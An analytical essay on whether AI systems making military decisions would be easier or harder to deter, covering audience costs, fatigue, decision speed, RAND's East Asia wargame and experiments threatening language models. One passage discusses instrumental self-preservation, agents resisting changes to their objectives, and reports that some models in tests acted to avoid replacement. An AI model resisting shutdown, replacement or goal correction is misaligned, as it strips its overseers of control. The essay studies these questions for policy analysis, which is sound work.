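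Expendable machines seem to make a threat less effective at preventing an incursion but make the incident less likely to escalate. Neither effect shows how an expendable decision-maker would behave, because people made the decisions both in Lin-Greenberg's games, whether they had lost a drone or an aircrew, and in Trump's case. Trump's stated reason concerned the lives of Iranians, and a machine in his place would have given those lives weight only if its objective or training had led it to.

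The drone's software was not deciding whether to enter a war. Sacks writes about autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets with minimal human input, which brings the machine closer to that decision, but his point about lower barriers to war still concerns the politicians who send them. In the wargames, the people who showed restraint had lost only a machine. If that machine also chose the response, the decision might no longer involve anyone who felt relieved that no one had died.

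### Why a machine might protect itself anyway

An agent can have a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions, because it couldn't win games while it was off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same means to them, including their own continued existence.

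This gives a threatener leverage. An agent that expects to score 1,000 points over the rest of its working life should give up an action worth 50 points if it thinks the action carries more than a 5% chance of its permanent destruction.

Backups remove most of this reason too. If the agent's owners could restore it after a delay that lost it only 10 points, it would still gain overall by accepting certain destruction in exchange for the 50. Bostrom noted that software agents can duplicate themselves, so preserving a particular copy need not matter much to them. Keeping their goals unchanged could matter more, because a future copy with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. An agent might therefore care more about a threat to alter its objective than about a threat to destroy its hardware. A foreign enemy will seldom be able to alter that objective, though the agent's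 owners usually can.

The argument also depends on the agent having a future to protect. A missile whose only goal is to hit a ship gains nothing by surviving the impact. An agent directing a long campaign has a reason to survive until the campaign ends, but not beyond that unless its objective continues. The claim that almost any goal leads to self-preservation is most convincing for agents with long plans, and many military systems have short ones.

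A wish to survive won't necessarily make the agent comply, either. If it can destroy the enemy's missiles before they launch, or move itself somewhere safer, it may do that instead of giving up what it wants. In artificial tests, some language models have acted to avoid replacement. This is evidence that a machine need not be indifferent to its own fate, but those models were resisting a threat rather than yielding to it. Similarly, the cornered leaders Goemans studied kept fighting because they wanted to survive.

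Safety measures could further weaken a machine's motive to preserve itself. Armed forces want machines that let their operators switch them off, and the easiest way to build one may be to make it indifferent to being switched off. That would also make it indifferent to an enemy's threat to destroy it. Designers might be able to train a system to accept shutdown by its own side while avoiding destruction by the enemy, but they would then have to trust it to tell the two apart during a war.

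### Experiments that threaten the model

For language models, researchers can attach a penalty to a choice and see whether the model avoids it. Geoff Keeling and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024). They told several models that the goal of a simple game was to score as many points as possible. In some versions, they said the highest-scoring option would cause the model pain, and they varied its stated intensity. In others, they said a lower-scoring option would give the model pleasure.

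Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made at least one clear trade-off between points and stated pain or pleasure. Most of their answers favored points while the pain or pleasure was mild, then switched to avoiding the pain or seeking the pleasure once it passed a certain level. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave up points to avoid even mild pain.

In the formula, the stated penalty had a weight above zero for these models. Where a model switched at a certain level of pain, a threatener could in principle find that level. The two Google models would have been very easy to deter within the game, because even the mildest threatened discomfort outweighed the points.

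These results are weak evidence of how a model would act in a crisis. The researchers stated the penalty as a rule of the game, so the models didn't have to judge whether somebody would carry out a threat. The points were worth nothing outside the game, and giving them up harmed nobody. The models may also have been imitating how people in their training text treat pain, and a points game can't show whether they would keep doing so when the stakes were serious. All these models are also several generations old.

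A 2025 experiment seems at first to point the other way. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had remarked that models tend to do better when threatened. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested this by adding threats or offers of a tip to difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally significantly changed how many questions the models answered correctly. Answers to individual questions sometimes changed a good deal, but nobody could predict whether a given threat would help or hurt.

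This doesn't show that threats have no effect on models. Brin's claim was about compellence, since the threat was supposed to make the model perform better. A model already giving its best answer cannot comply. Similarly, threatening a physics student during an exam wouldn't teach him any physics, and his unchanged marks wouldn't show that he didn't mind the threat. Deterrence concerns choices that the threatened party can make differently, and Keeling and colleagues gave their models such a choice.

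Neither experiment varied how likely the threat was to be carried out, so neither can be used to find a threshold probability. A better test would give a model a military objective and a tempting action, and separately vary the danger to the model, the danger to the country it serves and the chance that the enemy is bluffing. If the danger to the model changed its choices as much as an equal danger to the country, the model could reasonably be said to have a personal stake.

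### What to threaten instead

Until somebody shows that, a government facing an automated opponent would be unwise to rely on threatening the machine itself. The government could try deterrence by denial instead, but it would need to understand the machine's objective well enough to know what would count as failure. For example, even a strong air-defence battery won't deter an agent whose task is to use up the battery's missiles.

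The government could also threaten the other state's ports, factories or armed forces. If the machine's objective does not include protecting these, the threat can work only by influencing officials who can still overrule the machine.

Those officials also have lives and careers, so the reasoning behind PD-59 applies again. An official who delegates a decision to software is still within reach of enemy missiles. A rival could announce in advance that it will hold the country's leaders responsible for whatever their software does. A leader who believed this would have a personal reason to set tight limits on the software, or not to hand over the decision at all. But a leader who would face a coup for restraining the software might still not restrain it, just as he might have refused to back down himself.

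This threat is most effective before the officials hand over authority. Afterwards it works only if they can recall the machine, so the rival must leave them alive and able to reach it. Stone's question about Soviet command centres would apply to these officials too, because killing them could leave the machine running with nobody able to turn it off.

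## Domestic audiences: does answering to no one make it easier to yield?

Even a leader who doesn't fear a coup or execution has to explain at home why she gave way to a foreign threat. Her opponents will quote her earlier promises, and voters may decide she is weak. Political scientists call the penalty a leader faces at home for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down "audience costs". An AI system doesn't stand for election and has no party to keep happy. How much this difference matters depends on whether the system is making a threat or receiving one.

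### How a public commitment makes a threat believable

The standard account comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model of a dispute between two governments, each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Neither knows how willing the other is to fight. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on.

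Suppose a president would lose 8 points by fighting for a disputed island and 2 by conceding it immediately, and that each week of public confrontation adds 1 to the loss from conceding. She would lose 3 by giving up after one week and 7 after five. After six weeks, conceding is as bad for her as war, and from then on she would rather fight. She values the island no more than before, but her public statements have made backing down worse for her.

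The longer the president stays in the crisis, the more likely it is that she means to fight, because a bluffer would want to back down early, when doing so would hurt her less at home. Once her opponent sees that she would choose war over backing down, he does best to concede, unless backing down would now be worse for him than war. If both leaders come to prefer war to backing down before either has learned how determined the other is, they go to war.

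Fearon concluded that governments more accountable to a domestic audience, especially democracies, should tend to win such contests. Some authoritarian leaders also face audience costs, because generals or party officials can remove them.

### The same penalty on the receiving end

Now suppose that a prime minister has publicly promised to send warships through a strait, and a rival threatens to attack them if she does. Turning the ships back would mean breaking her promise in front of everyone. The penalty for backing down, A, works like the personal cost of giving in from the previous section and lowers the value of restraint from S to S − A. She refrains when

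p > (B − S + A) / (B + wC)

With the earlier values and full weight on the cost, a penalty of 3 raises her threshold from 0.08 to 0.11, so the rival must make its threat more believable or more severe to get the same result.

The table also covers the other role, in which the same decision-maker has made a public threat of its own. Carrying out the threat would mean a loss of 5, so it will do so only if backing down would mean a larger loss.

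| Penalty for backing down | Threshold when threatened, w = 1 | Threshold when threatened, w = 0.1 | Carries out its own threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.08 | 0.42 | no |
| A = 3 | 0.11 | 0.58 | no |
| A = 6 | 0.14 | 0.74 | yes |

A decision-maker with no audience is therefore less believable when it makes threats, but also freer to back down when threatened, which is a reason to expect threats against it to work better. The common claim that threats carry no weight when nobody can punish a machine for retreating conflates these two effects.

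The first half has an exception in automated launch systems, whose indifference to consequences can make a threat believable without an angry public.

The second half applies mainly to retreats that people can see. A prime minister who never announced the voyage can cancel it quietly without political damage, so much ordinary deterrence involves no audience costs for the target. Audience costs matter more in compellence, where the target often has to give way publicly, so a machine's freedom to yield should be most useful there.

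### How large is the penalty?

If audience costs are small in practice, not facing them makes it only slightly easier for a machine to yield. Michael Tomz produced the first direct evidence of these costs with experiments in public opinion surveys, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Respondents disapproved more of hypothetical presidents who threatened force in a foreign crisis and then backed down than of those who stayed out. This held under a wide range of conditions, and respondents who explained their disapproval tended to mention inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence.

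A survey question draws attention to the broken promise, but news coverage may not. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard raised this objection in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, concentrating on democracies that had threatened authoritarian governments. They deliberately chose cases that should have suited the theory, including the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved the clearest ultimatum. The British government backed down, and Snyder and Borghard judged that the public did not punish it for doing so. In the crises they examined, no public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

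Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders seldom commit themselves unambiguously, preferring to warn of "grave consequences" that they can define later. They also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier speech. When the public does punish a retreat, they note, it usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything, so it is hard to tell whether people object to the broken promise or to the policy.

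Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger tried to separate such objections experimentally in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016). They distinguish the penalty for inconsistency from a "belligerence cost", which people impose on a leader for threatening force at all. A leader who threatens and then retreats incurs both, so comparing that leader with one who stays out, and incurs neither, exaggerates how much people care about consistency. Kertzer and Brutger also found that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency. Researchers later repeated the experiment with about 14,000 people in seven countries and found audience costs in every country, but on average these were about half as large as in the original American sample. *What Is the Mechanism Underlying Audience Costs?* (2019) disputes the usual explanation, that voters are protecting the nation's reputation.

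In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco modeled repeated crises and estimated audience costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best fit the record of actual disputes. In their results, higher audience costs make a country stand firm and its opponents back down. Knowing this, the country also starts more disputes. A government without audience costs should therefore yield more readily and start fewer disputes. But these estimates depend on the model's assumptions, because the researchers inferred the punishments leaders would face rather than observing them.

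It is also unclear whether opponents notice the penalty. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) points out that audience costs can't work as a signal if people in the threatened country don't recognise them. The evidence from politicians is mixed. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that members of Israel's parliament treated hands-tying signals as evidence of resolve. But *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), by the same researchers, found that both American citizens and a group of elite decision-makers saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what Fearon's argument implies.

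A machine's lack of audience costs probably makes less difference than Fearon's theory suggests, in either role. The most reliable finding is that survey respondents disapprove somewhat more of a leader who has broken a public commitment. Removing a penalty of that size would lower the threshold only slightly for a leader who already cares about the threatened losses, and by more for one who cares little about them, as the column for w = 0.1 shows.

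### Threatening in public

A threat can also create a penalty for obeying it. Schelling compared this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Someone publicly invited to play also loses by declining. A prime minister who had promised nothing about the strait might still look cowardly if she kept her ships in port the day after a rival ordered her to.

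Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager ran a survey experiment on American adults that varied how aggressively a foreign adversary spoke. Roseanne McManus, in her comment *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion*, calls their results the strongest evidence to date that tough talk can backfire by raising audience costs for the other side. In the example, an insulting ultimatum that raised A from 0 to 12 would raise the prime minister's threshold from 0.08 to 0.20, so it would have to be much more believable than a polite private message to be equally effective.

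This gives a government threatening a human leader an awkward choice. A public threat is more believable because it puts the government's own reputation at stake, but it also humiliates the target. A machine with full authority would remove the problem of humiliation, because it would have no voters to face if it complied. The government could then commit itself as publicly as it liked.

Designers could bring the problem back by penalising retreat in the machine's objective, as in Payne's example of a system told to protect its side's credibility. Language models may bring it back without being designed to, since some models' output in simulated crises includes reputation as a reason not to concede.

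### A public that dislikes war

Audience costs push leaders towards fighting, but voters' dislike of wars and of their own soldiers' deaths pushes leaders away from it. A prime minister who doesn't personally care about casualties may still avoid them because she expects voters to remove her from office over them.

Fear of the voters raises the prime minister's cost weight in the formula. Suppose she would count only a tenth of the losses if she faced no election, but counts half because she does face one. Her threshold then falls from 0.42 to 0.15, while the threshold of a machine with a cost weight of 0.1 and no election to face stays at 0.42. She would be harder to deter than the machine only if her penalty for backing down exceeded 15, which is more than the whole gain she hoped for.

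These values are invented, but they show why "answering to no one" is not simply an advantage for whoever is making the threat. Without a public, the decision-maker has one less reason to fight on, but also one less reason to mind the damage. Tomz's experiment could not show which matters more. As Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), he measured how much backing down hurts a leader politically without comparing it with how much going to war does. They therefore measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war, which allows the comparison a threatened leader has to make.

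Politicians seem to respond to what the public wants. Schwartz and Horowitz describe experiments on members of the Knesset by Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. The same fear should restrain them when the public opposes force, but it could also push a cautious politician into a popular war.

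Some of this is restraint rather than deterrence, because voters might punish a leader for an unprovoked attack, or even for threatening one, however the enemy responded. Voters' aversion to casualties supports deterrence more directly, because it makes the enemy's ability to kill soldiers matter to a leader who is safe in the capital.

Designers could write casualties and a penalty for starting a war into a machine's objective, but they would have to decide in advance how much each should count. An elected leader can keep checking what the public will tolerate, although she may get it wrong. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. Some of the caution leaders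 show on the public's behalf may therefore rest on a mistake, and a machine supplied with accurate polls might be less cautious.

### Who answers for a machine's retreat?

A leader who delegates decisions to a machine can still lose an election over what it does. If an agent steering drones towards a disputed island receives a credible warning and turns them back, the opposition will ask who was responsible for the retreat. If voters blame the leader, she still faces the audience cost, and she may tell her engineers to make the system less likely to back down next time. If voters accept that the decision was the machine's, the penalty may disappear.

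Leaders already have ways to escape blame for backing down, and AI could make one of them easier to use. Snyder and Borghard describe a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which respondents penalized a president much less for backing down when the president could point to new information that made retreat sensible. They also cite Ronald Reagan's administration, which backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. An AI forecast that the drones would be shot down could also serve as new information, and a government could obtain one whenever it needed an excuse.

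Leaders might also be able to use the excuse when their adversary has the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders could more easily justify breaking an earlier promise if they could tell voters they now faced an automated nuclear threat. A president may find it less embarrassing to yield to a computer that cannot reconsider than to a rival who might have been bluffing.

People seem inclined to shift responsibility onto machines. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, people facing a real moral decision delegated it significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. Shifting responsibility was part of the reason, and some participants appeared to adjust their beliefs about the AI's abilities to suit themselves. This shows that people want to use AI as cover, but not that voters would accept that cover.

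Research on how observers assign blame has focused on harm. Zachary Zwald, Ryan Kennedy and Adam Ozer, in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), varied the autonomy of military systems and studied how much Americans blamed drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants on harm that a human and a machine, both acting autonomously, had contributed to. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human who set an innocent goal and an AI that pursued it by illegal means.

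In all these cases, people complain that somebody or something caused damage. After a retreat, there may be no victims, and people complain that the government gave something up. Voters might excuse a president when her software bombs the wrong building but still blame her when it abandons an island. To find out, researchers would need to repeat Tomz's experiment with an added condition in which an AI system, acting under the president's authority, decides to back down.

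They would also need to vary the machine's advice in cases where a human makes the final decision. A president who yields on an AI's recommendation can say she followed the best available analysis. If the AI recommended standing firm and somebody leaks this, her retreat looks like a personal failure of nerve. She might then find it harder to back down than if she had never consulted the machine.

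## Fatigue, delay and speed: is there time for a threat to work?

A leader who can accept the consequences of yielding still needs time to yield. Her rival has to send the threat, and she has to understand it, decide whether to believe it and find out what will happen if she complies. She also tires as the confrontation goes on. An AI doesn't tire, but it may decide before a rival has sent a threat.

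### Thirteen days in 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and that day he leaned towards bombing the sites. He and his advisers kept the discovery secret for most of a week while they argued. By the time he spoke on television on 22 October, he had chosen a naval blockade instead. His brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

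Khrushchev used the following days to reconsider too. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back before they reached the blockade line. On 26 October, he privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, in confidence, that the United States would remove those missiles. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October.

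A machine in Khrushchev's place might have weighed the blockade in seconds. But when Kennedy announced it on 22 October, he had not yet promised not to invade Cuba or to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Both promises made complying more attractive, and people needed time to think of them, argue about them and pass them on. A machine that made its final choice that day would have compared defiance with a worse alternative than the one Khrushchev eventually accepted. A target that thinks faster can understand a threat sooner, but its human opponent still needs time to improve the terms.

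Slow communication also caused trouble. Washington told Moscow on 24 October that American ships would drop small explosive charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, but the crews apparently never heard about it. Three days later, charges went off around the submarine B-59, whose crew were exhausted, overheated and out of contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him.

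The strain of waiting can push a government towards war. In *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, T. V. Paul uses President George Bush's decision to attack Iraq in January 1991 as an example of time pressure. Bush could not easily have kept hundreds of thousands of troops waiting in the desert, or held his coalition together, indefinitely.

### What lost sleep does to judgement

Some commanders have treated rest as part of their job. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who led the American Pacific fleet in the Second World War, delegated routine work and made time for recreational shooting so that he would be sharp when a crisis came, according to the Lowy Institute. The institute also notes that China concentrates decisions in a small circle of leaders, who would come under enormous pressure in a crisis.

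Laboratory research supports Nimitz's caution, though not uniformly. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of 25 studies, found that 16 of them linked lost sleep to worse decisions. In one study, people took more risks in two tasks after several nights of shortened sleep, but a single sleepless night made no significant difference. Another found that people were worse at combining different pieces of information to judge probabilities after several short nights than after one sleepless night. In a long crisis, leaders are more likely to have several short nights than a single sleepless one.

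Counting studies doesn't show how large the effect is, but for memory there are estimates. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* pooled earlier experiments and found that losing sleep before learning something reduced people's later performance by an average of 0.62 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Losing sleep after learning reduced it by 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger figure means that about 73% of rested people would do better than the average person who had lost sleep before learning. A president who can't remember exactly what the enemy demanded is at a disadvantage in deciding whether to comply, but these figures don't directly measure her appetite for risk.

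Deprivation also doesn't reliably make people impatient. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reviewed experiments on how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. The effects ranged from 1.98 standard deviations towards patience to 1.81 towards impatience, although the experiments covered hunger, drug withdrawal and shortage of money as well as lost sleep.

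Tiredness therefore probably makes a leader less predictable, but not consistently easier or harder to deter. Suppose that the true chance of retaliation is 15% and her threshold probability is 8%, as in the earlier example. When she is rested, her estimates fall between 10% and 20%, so she always holds back. When she is tired, they might fall anywhere between zero and 30%. If every estimate in that range is equally likely, she will act about a quarter of the time. The same confusion could make a weak threat more effective, because she might overestimate a danger she would dismiss when rested. But a government relying on a strong threat has more to lose than to gain from an exhausted opponent.

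### Outlasting a machine

Blockades, sieges and repeated false alarms work partly by exhausting people. An air-defence crew that has rushed to its posts every night for a month may be slower when a real attack comes, and its government may become readier to settle. Software doesn't need to sleep between alarms, and uncrewed aircraft can stay in the air longer than crewed ones. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, report that B-2 bomber pilots have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 and could stay up for several days with refuelling.

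A machine doesn't tire, which removes one way of forcing it to stop something and should make compellence harder. Tirelessness matters less for deterrence, where the threatener usually wants nothing to happen and can wait too. A long confrontation still uses up fuel, spare parts and money, and these losses can influence the machine if its objective counts them, or influence the officials who supervise it. The machine also won't do something reckless just to end the strain, as the captain of B-59 may nearly have done.

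Staying the same throughout a crisis also has a disadvantage. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute, describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan in which an AI system and a team of people each played the American National Security Council, which advises the president. The people moved their attention from immediate provocations to broader strategic concerns as the game went on, while the AI kept essentially the same priorities. This steadiness could help a threatener who already knew the AI's priorities, but could frustrate one who hoped they would change after a week. One game can't show whether another AI, or the same one in another crisis, would be as steady.

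Language models can also get worse over long tasks, for reasons unrelated to tiredness. A model works from a record of the task. As the record grows, the model may lose track of an early detail or build on its own earlier mistake, and software that shortens the record may omit something important. Suppose that on the first day of a crisis, a rival threatens to attack but promises not to if the model's side keeps its ships in port. If a summary on the ninth day includes the threat but not the promise, the model no longer has a reason to comply.

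Newer models can work for much longer than older ones before this becomes a serious problem. Operators can also start a fresh copy with a carefully checked summary, which isn't possible with an exhausted human leader.

### Acting before the warning arrives

Suppose a delegated agent is considering an attack on a radar station. It estimates a 5% chance of retaliation and will attack if the chance is below 8%. The rival notices the preparations and drafts a warning that would raise the agent's estimate to 20%, but its officials need ten minutes to approve and send it. If the agent decides within ten seconds, it attacks before receiving a warning that would have deterred it.

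A threat made well in advance avoids this problem. If the rival announced months ago that it would retaliate for any attack on its radar stations, engineers could have included that danger in the agent's objective, and the agent would need no extra time to take it into account. Speed most weakens threats that people devise during a crisis and demands that an agent stop something it has already started. The rival could automate its warnings too, but a warning that no official has approved may be less believable.

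Armed forces have a reason to remove delays, because they may need to react faster than people can. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses this problem using the example of the Phalanx, a last-ditch defensive gun system on American warships. Shooting down a missile that is about to hit the ship requires no diplomatic judgement, but the drive for speed extends well beyond such weapons. In May 2025, according to Defense One (2025), Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, called for decisions that were "more, faster, better, smarter" with the help of AI.

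Designers could instead use a machine's lack of fear to slow it down. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping Killer Robots* reports an argument that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in the dark because waiting could kill him, while a robot's owners can let it wait and look again. They might change its instructions once the robot became expensive or the enemy started to exploit the delay.

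A pause gives a warning time to arrive, but the AI still has to use that time well. In simulated crises, some language models have behaved quite differently once they had a deadline.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame about these problems. Johnson's claim that machines read signals badly is based on this wargame. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. Human players directed the two sides.

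An account published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy organisation, describes the game move by move. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large naval exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to operate fully autonomously, and China only watched.

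China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, used AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies retaliated by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.

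China then launched a full missile attack on the fleet around the islands. The allied ships took damage and casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

The two sides had combined people and machines in opposite ways:

| | Japan and the United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who made most decisions | People | Machines |
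| What was mostly on the battlefield | Machines | People |
| RAND's view of this combination | Escalation less likely, miscalculation less costly | Escalation extremely likely, miscalculation more costly |
| Position in the game | Mostly reacting | Largely deciding when to escalate |

RAND reasons that human decision-makers can intervene before a mistake grows, and that losing machines on the battlefield creates less pressure for revenge than losing people. But this more cautious combination of human decision-makers and machine forces left Japan and the United States reacting to China's choices.

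RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to escalation that the players did not intend. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Players found a new way to signal resolve, by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. A government that switches its missile defences to automatic shows that it is ready to fight, but also leaves itself less time to change its mind.

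The moves are stronger evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The lone destroyer baffled the American side, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. People on the allied side then chose to sink a crewed submarine. All of these steps could have happened in a slower game. Because no computer took part, the conclusion about signals is an informed judgement.

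The game also cannot separate the effect of machine decisions from the effect of playing China. China relied on machines to decide, but it was also the side trying to change the situation, and it had its own players and goals. If the teams had swapped their combinations of people and machines, China might still have escalated first. The Sasakawa account cautions that a wargame's course depends on who plays it.

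War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, notes that much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how the players reach their decisions. To measure how often something happens, researchers need to repeat the game under controlled conditions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* came closer to this in 2023 with crisis simulations run as a randomised trial, which varied how much experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI. That design can show how uncertainty about an opponent's AI affects people, but it doesn't test how an AI responds to a threat.

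### When restraint looks like an opportunity

Burgess Laird, a contributor to the RAND study, writes in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that if one side reduces its attacks to make room for negotiations, a system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may misread this as an opportunity and attack harder. In 1962, such a system might have treated the Soviet ships that stopped short of the blockade as easier targets.

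Engineers could instruct a system to treat a lull as a possible offer. The enemy could then gain time to reload by reducing its attacks. Human commanders face the same trick, but they can ask their government whether anybody is negotiating. A machine could check this too, if its owners kept the information up to date and the war left enough time.

### Horowitz on speed

*When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examines how autonomous weapons affect arms races, the stability of deterrence and escalation in wartime. It concentrates on two features of these weapons, as GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* explains: they may operate faster, and people may have less control over what they do in battle.

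Speed can strengthen a threat of denial. If a defender's machines can respond before an attacker consolidates its first gains, the attacker has less reason to expect success. But speed helps whichever side uses it better. NTI's *Risky Business* cites Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can also make a country lose faster.

A government that expects to lose this way has a reason to strike first, since waiting no longer looks safe. A rival's fast weapons can create this fear even if the rival has no plan to attack. A delegated agent could reach the same conclusion without panicking, because striking first may score better than waiting.

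Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could also give leaders longer to decide, by processing warnings and delivering orders more quickly. If software cuts the time needed to analyse a radar track from five minutes to one, the president gains four minutes. She loses that time if the enemy's weapons arrive four minutes sooner, or if her armed forces use it to begin their attack earlier.

### Why states might keep the ability to recall

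Governments can see these dangers and have good reasons to avoid them. No leader benefits from a war her own software started by mistake, and a system she cannot call back takes away choices she may badly want later. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states have historically limited automation in the aircraft, submarines and other platforms that launch nuclear weapons, so people keep control over targeting and the decision to strike. In 2016, General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he liked having a "man in the loop" for bombers with a nuclear mission.

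Keeping that control requires a communications link, which an enemy can jam or hack. Cutting the link makes the system harder to hack, but then no one can recall it. Armed forces can program an aircraft to fly home if it loses contact, but such measures don't always work. An American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011, and Iran obtained sensitive technology from it.

A slow weapon may be impossible to stop. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Status-6, would take more than a day and a half to reach New York at its reported top speed. That is long enough for two governments to exchange threats and agree to end a war. But if nobody can contact the torpedo after launch, the agreement won't stop it. A threat would have a better chance of working against a much faster drone that obeys an order to turn around.

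Governments that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may still be tempted to give up control, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that awareness of the risks will make decision-makers more careful. There is little evidence yet of how armed forces will use modern AI in their nuclear systems.

Competition could weaken that caution. ECFR's *Flash Wars* argues that when one state deploys faster autonomous weapons, others will feel they have to follow, even those that would have preferred not to. The pressure is probably strongest in conventional war, where a slow response can lose a ship without threatening the country's survival. A government might therefore keep its nuclear missiles under tight human control while giving its drones and air defences considerable autonomy. Those weapons could then fight the first few minutes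 of a war before a rival had made any threat.

Designers could build in a pause at the point where a threat matters most. For example, they might let a system shoot down incoming drones on its own but require it to wait for approval before attacking the base that launched them. A rival that knew about the pause could direct its warning to the officials who would have to approve the attack. Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, through which states would share information about the systems they deploy. States might still hesitate to reveal exactly where a system pauses, because an enemy could plan its attack around the delay.

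## Steady calculation: the case that machines would be easier to deter

Leaders can misjudge a threat even when they have weeks to consider it. In April 1982, Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, expecting Britain to protest but not to fight. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in June. In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), written with Robert Jervis and Janice Gross Stein, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that Argentina's rulers, who were unpopular and wanted a victory, had convinced themselves that it would be easy.

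Jervis, Lebow and Stein thought such errors were common. Leaders who feel they must act tend to play down evidence that acting will go badly, and leaders with a fixed idea of an opponent tend to fit new evidence to it. Their advisers don't reliably correct them. The Lowy Institute's *When confidence becomes policy* points out that advisers have reputations to protect, which can skew what they hold back or present as urgent. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* mentions groupthink among the mental shortcuts people use to judge whom to trust.

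A machine without these habits might be much easier to deter. Suppose its objective counts the threatened loss, and it has accurate information about the threat and time to process both. It will then refrain whenever restraint is the better choice, even after an insult or a month of false alarms. This is the optimists' best case, and it doesn't require the machine to be wise or peaceful.

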